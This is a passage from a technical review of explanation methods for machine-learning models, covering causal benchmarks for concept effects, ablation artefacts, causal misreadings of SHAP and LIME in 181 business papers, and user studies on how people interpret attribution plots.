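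CEBaB's reference effects depend on how people choose to edit a text. Toker and colleagues instead specified the whole process that produces the text. They built three datasets: interviews about workplace violence against nurses, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each has a causal graph with at least eight concepts. After changing one concept, they recalculated its consequences and had GPT-4o write the new text with the same narrative template and imagined author. The graphs include confounders and mediators, which CEBaB's simpler graph hardly covers.

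They score an explanation by its distance from the true effects and by how often it puts two concept changes in the right order:

| Method | Average error (lower is better) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Texts rewritten by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

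Matching compares the output for a text with the output for a similar existing text that has the new concept value. Concept erasure removes a concept's direction from the hidden vectors. The last two methods did no better than random guessing, which would put about half of the pairs in the right order.

Rewriting had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB used as ground truth, but not at reproducing the consequences of a change in a causal process. Their own benchmark may favour matching for a similar reason, since the matched texts and test texts come from the same artificial process. Its causal graphs are also invented, though plausible, so the scores may not carry over to texts written by people.

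ConceptSHAP, the one method in the benchmark that produces Shapley values for concepts, ranks concepts over a whole dataset. In the two examples that Toker and colleagues list, it placed only one of the three most influential concepts among its top three. For a model that predicts violence, its top three were gender, race and seniority, while the largest effects came from gender, department and age.

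The same data can be used to compare a concept's effect on a model's prediction with its effect in the simulated world. In the hiring data, changing gender had a true effect of 0.37 on the outcome. Its effect on the prediction was 0.43 for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the data, and 0.21 for GPT-4o, which was not trained on them. Even a perfect explanation of DeBERTa would therefore overstate the effect of gender on the outcome.

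### Does ablation create unnatural states?

One objection is that removing a component puts the network in a state that no real input produces, much as interventional Shapley values can rely on impossible inputs. The measured effect might then be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

The analysis by Ahmad and colleagues makes the objection precise. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so the midpoint $m$ is 2. Fixing the activation at $v$ gives a signal strength of

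$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a strength of −2, which is beyond the −1 of its false partner. For the false statement it gives +2, twice the normal strength, so "removing" the neuron makes the model more certain that the false statement is false. Replacing the activation with its average over the dataset is often gentler, but not always. If another pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4 and the average is 2, the statement with 2.6 gets a strength of −5.

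A patch that has several times the effect of exchanging the whole answer has probably created a state that neither answer would produce. This may have happened in the reward-model study, where patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30 units in the helpfulness example, although preferred and rejected answers in that category differ by only 6.4 units on average. Nadaf's software can flag patches that are far from the activations in ordinary data, though an unusual state with a small effect may be harmless.

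The objection is weaker when the changed value is a common one. About 87% of the sparse-autoencoder activations in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study are zero, so setting one to zero gives it a common value, though the resulting combination of features may still be rare. They also compare each intervention with a run that replaces the hidden vector with the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors don't count as effects of the feature.

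Researchers can reduce the problem further by using values from a matched input, as Ahmad and colleagues do, and by testing several strengths within the natural range. If the effect grows steadily over that range, it doesn't depend on an extreme state. Zero ablation is still useful to an engineer who wants to delete a component, because the network will then run without it. Estimating how much the component's normal variation matters requires an intervention that stays within that variation.

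## How often the causal reading is made and how often it is right

A list of contributions alone doesn't show whether changing a feature would change the outcome, yet many published studies draw causal conclusions from one. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They also simulated data with known effects to test how often such conclusions would be right.

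### A review of 181 business papers

The figures here come from the March 2026 version of the review. Wang and colleagues first searched Web of Science for papers in management, economics, supply chains and operations research that mentioned SHAP or LIME, and added working papers from SSRN. They screened the more than one thousand results by hand, keeping papers that used either method substantively, and stopped when they had 150. They then went through the journals on three lists of leading business publications and found 56 such papers. Removing duplicates left 181 papers.

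Human coders judged whether each paper applied its explanations only to the model, clearly extended them to the real outcome, or was ambiguous. The language model GPT-5.2 also assessed each paper. Its assessment counted as misuse only if the paper nowhere limited its claims to the model, described the real outcome, derived advice for managers from the explanations, and received a severity rating of 4. Where the human and machine labels differed, the researchers reread the paper and decided. Nobody could repeat the procedure exactly, because the severity scale in the published instructions ends at 3.

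Of the 181 papers, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME, with some using both. Almost all (97.8%) used the attributions to judge how much each feature mattered, and three quarters (75.4%) read a direction from them. Fewer (42.5%) went on to draw conclusions about the data or the world. That rate was 16.1% in the leading journals (9 of 56 papers) and 54% elsewhere (68 of 125).

These rates don't carry over directly to business research as a whole, because the first search stopped at a fixed number and the second added leading journals. They also include more than causal claims, since under the instructions to GPT-5.2 even a statement of association, such as "X is associated with higher Y", counts as misuse if it concerns the real outcome. Many of the papers probably did assume an effect, though, because advice to change a feature makes sense only if the change would alter the outcome. One paper,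 for example, used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and then recommended action to managers.

### Direction and strength in simulated data

To check such conclusions, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. Each dataset had 10, 20 or 30 features, and the outcome depended on a weighted sum of the features plus 0, 5 or 10 squared terms and 0, 5 or 10 products of two features. For each dataset they trained several kinds of model, including XGBoost and neural networks, and explained the best one.

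These datasets are easier than most real ones. They have little noise and no hidden confounders, so they can't produce the error about discounts seen in the retention simulation. In each dataset, only one feature is built to correlate with another. The scores therefore measure how well the explanations do under favourable conditions.

Direction alignment measures whether an attribution moves the same way as the outcome. The researchers shift one feature by $\delta$, hold the others fixed, and calculate two changes:

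$$\Delta e = e_j(x + \delta) - e_j(x), \qquad \Delta Y = G(x + \delta) - G(x)$$

Here $e_j$ is the SHAP value of the shifted feature and $G$ is the true process. The attribution is right if the changes in $e_j$ and $G$ have the same sign or are both negligible. The score is the share of right attributions across many cases and shifts of one, two and three standard deviations in each direction. For LIME, $\Delta e$ is the coefficient times a small shift. The other features stay fixed, so the score measures only direct effects.

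If the house-price formula were the true law of prices, ageing the house from 10 to 20 years would lower its price from 270 to 240 thousand and its age contribution from +30 to 0. Both fall, so SHAP gets the direction right. But a reader who took the +30 to mean that age raises prices would be wrong. Wang and colleagues list the claim that positive SHAP values show a "facilitative effect" among their typical examples from the literature, so their measure can count SHAP as right even where some of the readings it is meant to check are wrong.

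Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by average absolute SHAP value, one for the trained model and one for the true process. It is their rank correlation,

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_j (R_j - R^*_j)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

where $R_j$ and $R^*_j$ are the two ranks of feature $j$ and $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, a value of 0.5 means that a feature is typically about three places from its true rank. Because the true ranking also consists of SHAP values, the score shows whether the trained model resembles the true process. It can't show whether an average SHAP value is a good measure of importance in the first place.

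Both methods scored well on average, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME, but the distributions had long tails of poor results. In the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, although its direction alignment fell less far. LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues plot these distributions as smooth curves and don't count the datasets in the tails, so the rate of serious failures is unclear. The direction scores cover only the five features with the largest average attributions in each dataset.

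Some of LIME's problems come from the method itself. Wang and colleagues point to the way it divides features into bins, which gave age a positive coefficient in the house example. They prove that a version without bins recovers the slopes of a linear model when the features are independent and normally distributed and there are many samples.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A model that predicts badly usually fails to capture part of how the outcome arises, and an accurate explanation of the model will reproduce that error. To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained twelve XGBoost models per dataset, with accuracies between 70% and 90%. SHAP's direction alignment was 0.104 higher for each five-percentage-point increase in accuracy.

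They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary needs qualifying, because accuracy can also be low when the outcome is noisy. In a separate demonstration about app downloads, their model reached only 72% accuracy. They attribute this mainly to noise, since the same training procedure could reach at least 98% under a different noise setting. With enough cases, a regression of the right form can estimate effects correctly from noisy data even though it predicts individual cases poorly. A model's accuracy is therefore better judged by how close it comes to the best accuracy the data allow.

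Many different models can predict almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features by SHAP. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20, but the gap was much larger for some features. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh in another.

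Correlation between features makes such disagreement cheap. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, which has a variance of 1, and $x_2$ has the same variance and a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$. The model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ is wrong by $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, so its error variance is

$$0.25 \times 2 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.025$$

The model explains 97.5% of the variation in the outcome while giving half the weight to a feature with no effect. If the two features were independent, the same weights would raise the error variance to 0.5, and training would easily rule them out.

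Wang and colleagues identify correlation as the main cause of misalignment in their data. By design, correlation is severe in some of their datasets and absent in others. A third of the datasets use a correlation of 1, which makes one column an exact copy of another. No amount of data could show which of the two affects the outcome. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain many moderately correlated features rather than a single correlated pair.

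Squared terms and products also went with lower alignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more complex process leaves room for more models that fit equally well. Products can cause errors even when the model is perfect. Suppose the true process is $x_1 + x_1x_2$, where both features are independent and average zero, and the model has learned it exactly. The interventional Shapley value of $x_1$ is then

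$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

For a case with $x_2 = -1.5$, raising $x_1$ by one lowers the outcome by 0.5 but raises the Shapley value by 0.25. Greater accuracy would not remove this mismatch, because the Shapley average includes orders in which $x_2$ is still absent, and in those orders a higher $x_1$ raises the expected output.

### Agreement between models as a warning sign

An analyst with real data can't compute either alignment score, because both require the true process. But anyone can train several good models and check whether they agree. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this check on their sets of ten models. Explanation agreement is the average rank correlation between the models' feature rankings, and prediction agreement is the share of cases to which two models give the same label. They then correlated each with the alignment scores across datasets:

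| Method | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Explanation agreement is a useful guide to whether a ranking of features is right. It accounts for about 63% of the variation in SHAP's strength alignment, but only about 11% of the variation in direction alignment. Prediction agreement accounts for slightly more of the variation in direction alignment. Explanation agreement is therefore little help to a manager deciding whether to raise or lower a discount.

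Agreement among models doesn't establish a causal effect, because the models can share an error. If a confounder is missing from the data, ten models trained on the same columns will probably all attribute its effect to the same wrong feature. Disagreement is still a good reason to distrust a ranking.

Wang and colleagues tried averaging the explanations of the ten models, but their paper gives conflicting results. The main text reports that SHAP's direction alignment improved, while the appendix reports that it fell significantly. Increasing SHAP's background data from 500 to 2,000 cases made no significant difference. The tails of poor results remained in all their checks.

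### What readers infer from contributions

Researchers wrote the reviewed papers, and most of them had trained the models themselves. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested people who only see the finished plot. Their 546 participants, 267 in a first study and 279 in a follow-up, all had at least a bachelor's degree. They looked at explanations of predicted house prices in Boston and answered nine questions about each of two plots.

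The study compared three ways of drawing the same SHAP values. A bar chart shows one bar per feature. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the base value to the prediction. A force plot puts positive contributions on one side of the prediction and negative ones on the other. Participants did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even on questions about adding contributions, which waterfall plots should make easier. In the first study, the force plot roughly halved the odds of a correct answer to the most basic questions. For the follow-up, Collaris and colleagues redesigned the waterfall and force plots, for instance moving positive contributions to the right, but this brought no notable improvement.

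One question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", for the reasons formalized in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but 91% of participants expected the prediction to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, for example by assuming that more crime must lower house prices. Some guesses may have been right about the model, but the plot did not support them. If the suspicion is correct, people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own causal beliefs and may then take the explanation as confirming them.

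In the combined data, participants who reported knowing more about AI found the plots more informative but scored slightly lower.

People also overestimate what they have learned from contributions. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues showed participants a table of loan requests, with each entry shaded by its SHAP value. A random forest predicted the risk of default from seven features. Forty participants worked with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did the study on their own. Both groups explored the table, explained in writing how the model worked, and answered eight questions about its predictions for new requests. They repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7 during the study.

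The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers had lowered their rating. The crowd workers' average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when they first saw the SHAP values, then fell to 3.64 after they saw their test results, so they finished less confident than before they saw any explanation. Any hard test might lower confidence, and no group took the test without SHAP values, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped or hurt understanding. It does show that feeling well informed by SHAP values doesn't reliably mean being able to predict the model.

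These two studies concern beliefs about the model, while a field experiment at a public employment service looked at decisions. Counsellors used an XGBoost model to help them judge which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment, and one group also saw SHAP values. That group made worse decisions when the explanation conflicted with their beliefs about a feature it displayed. The researchers suggest that the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones, so the counsellors gave it too much causal weight. This result doesn't imply that SHAP values made decisions worse on average.

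### Counterfactual explanations and causal beliefs

The most direct test of causal beliefs used counterfactual explanations rather than additive attributions. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 participants in total. In the first, 93 people had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

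Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that Tom change each factor to earn more. The prediction alone made no significant difference to these ratings, but the counterfactual explanations raised them (p < 0.001). The explanations didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salaries. People therefore seem to have inferred what would work in the world from a statement about the system's output, without first deciding that the factor was a better predictor.

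In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causal relationships. This warning reduced the explanations' effect on causal beliefs.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to additive explanations. The effect may be weaker for them, because a counterfactual sentence states a change and its result, and so already sounds like advice, whereas a contribution of +30 for age states no change. But most of Collaris and colleagues' participants were willing to turn contributions into predictions about a changed input, which a counterfactual explanation already provides. An experiment that measured the recommendations people make after seeing SHAP values, with and without a warning, would settle the question.

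### Proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite as a good example a study that used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. The second step still needs the causal assumptions discussed earlier, so switching methods does not correct for a missing confounder.

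A simpler remedy is to change the wording. In their coding instructions, Wang and colleagues accept "Feature X increases the predicted probability" and reject "Feature X increases customer churn". The accepted wording makes no claim about the world, but it can still be false. In the house model, for example, age has an attribution of +30, but "Age increases the estimate" would be false. "Being ten years younger than average adds 30 thousand to this estimate" is correct because it includes the comparison.

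In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed that researchers use a ten-item checklist to report the assumptions behind an attribution. Their survey groups these assumptions into five choices, not all of which apply to every method: the value function, the reference, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes backwards through a network.

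Reporting these choices would let others reproduce the numbers and explain many disagreements between methods. But a company could report all five and still wrongly conclude from a SHAP plot that discounts drive customers away. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. A study that recommends action should therefore also name the confounders it considered and explain why it treats each feature as a cause of the outcome.

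There is little evidence that these remedies work. Sarpong and Commey based their checklist on a review of 105 works, not on an experiment with readers. Wang and colleagues tested agreement between models only on simulated data. Tešić and Hahn tested their warning on people, but with counterfactual explanations. The warning weakened the causal reading but was not shown to remove it.
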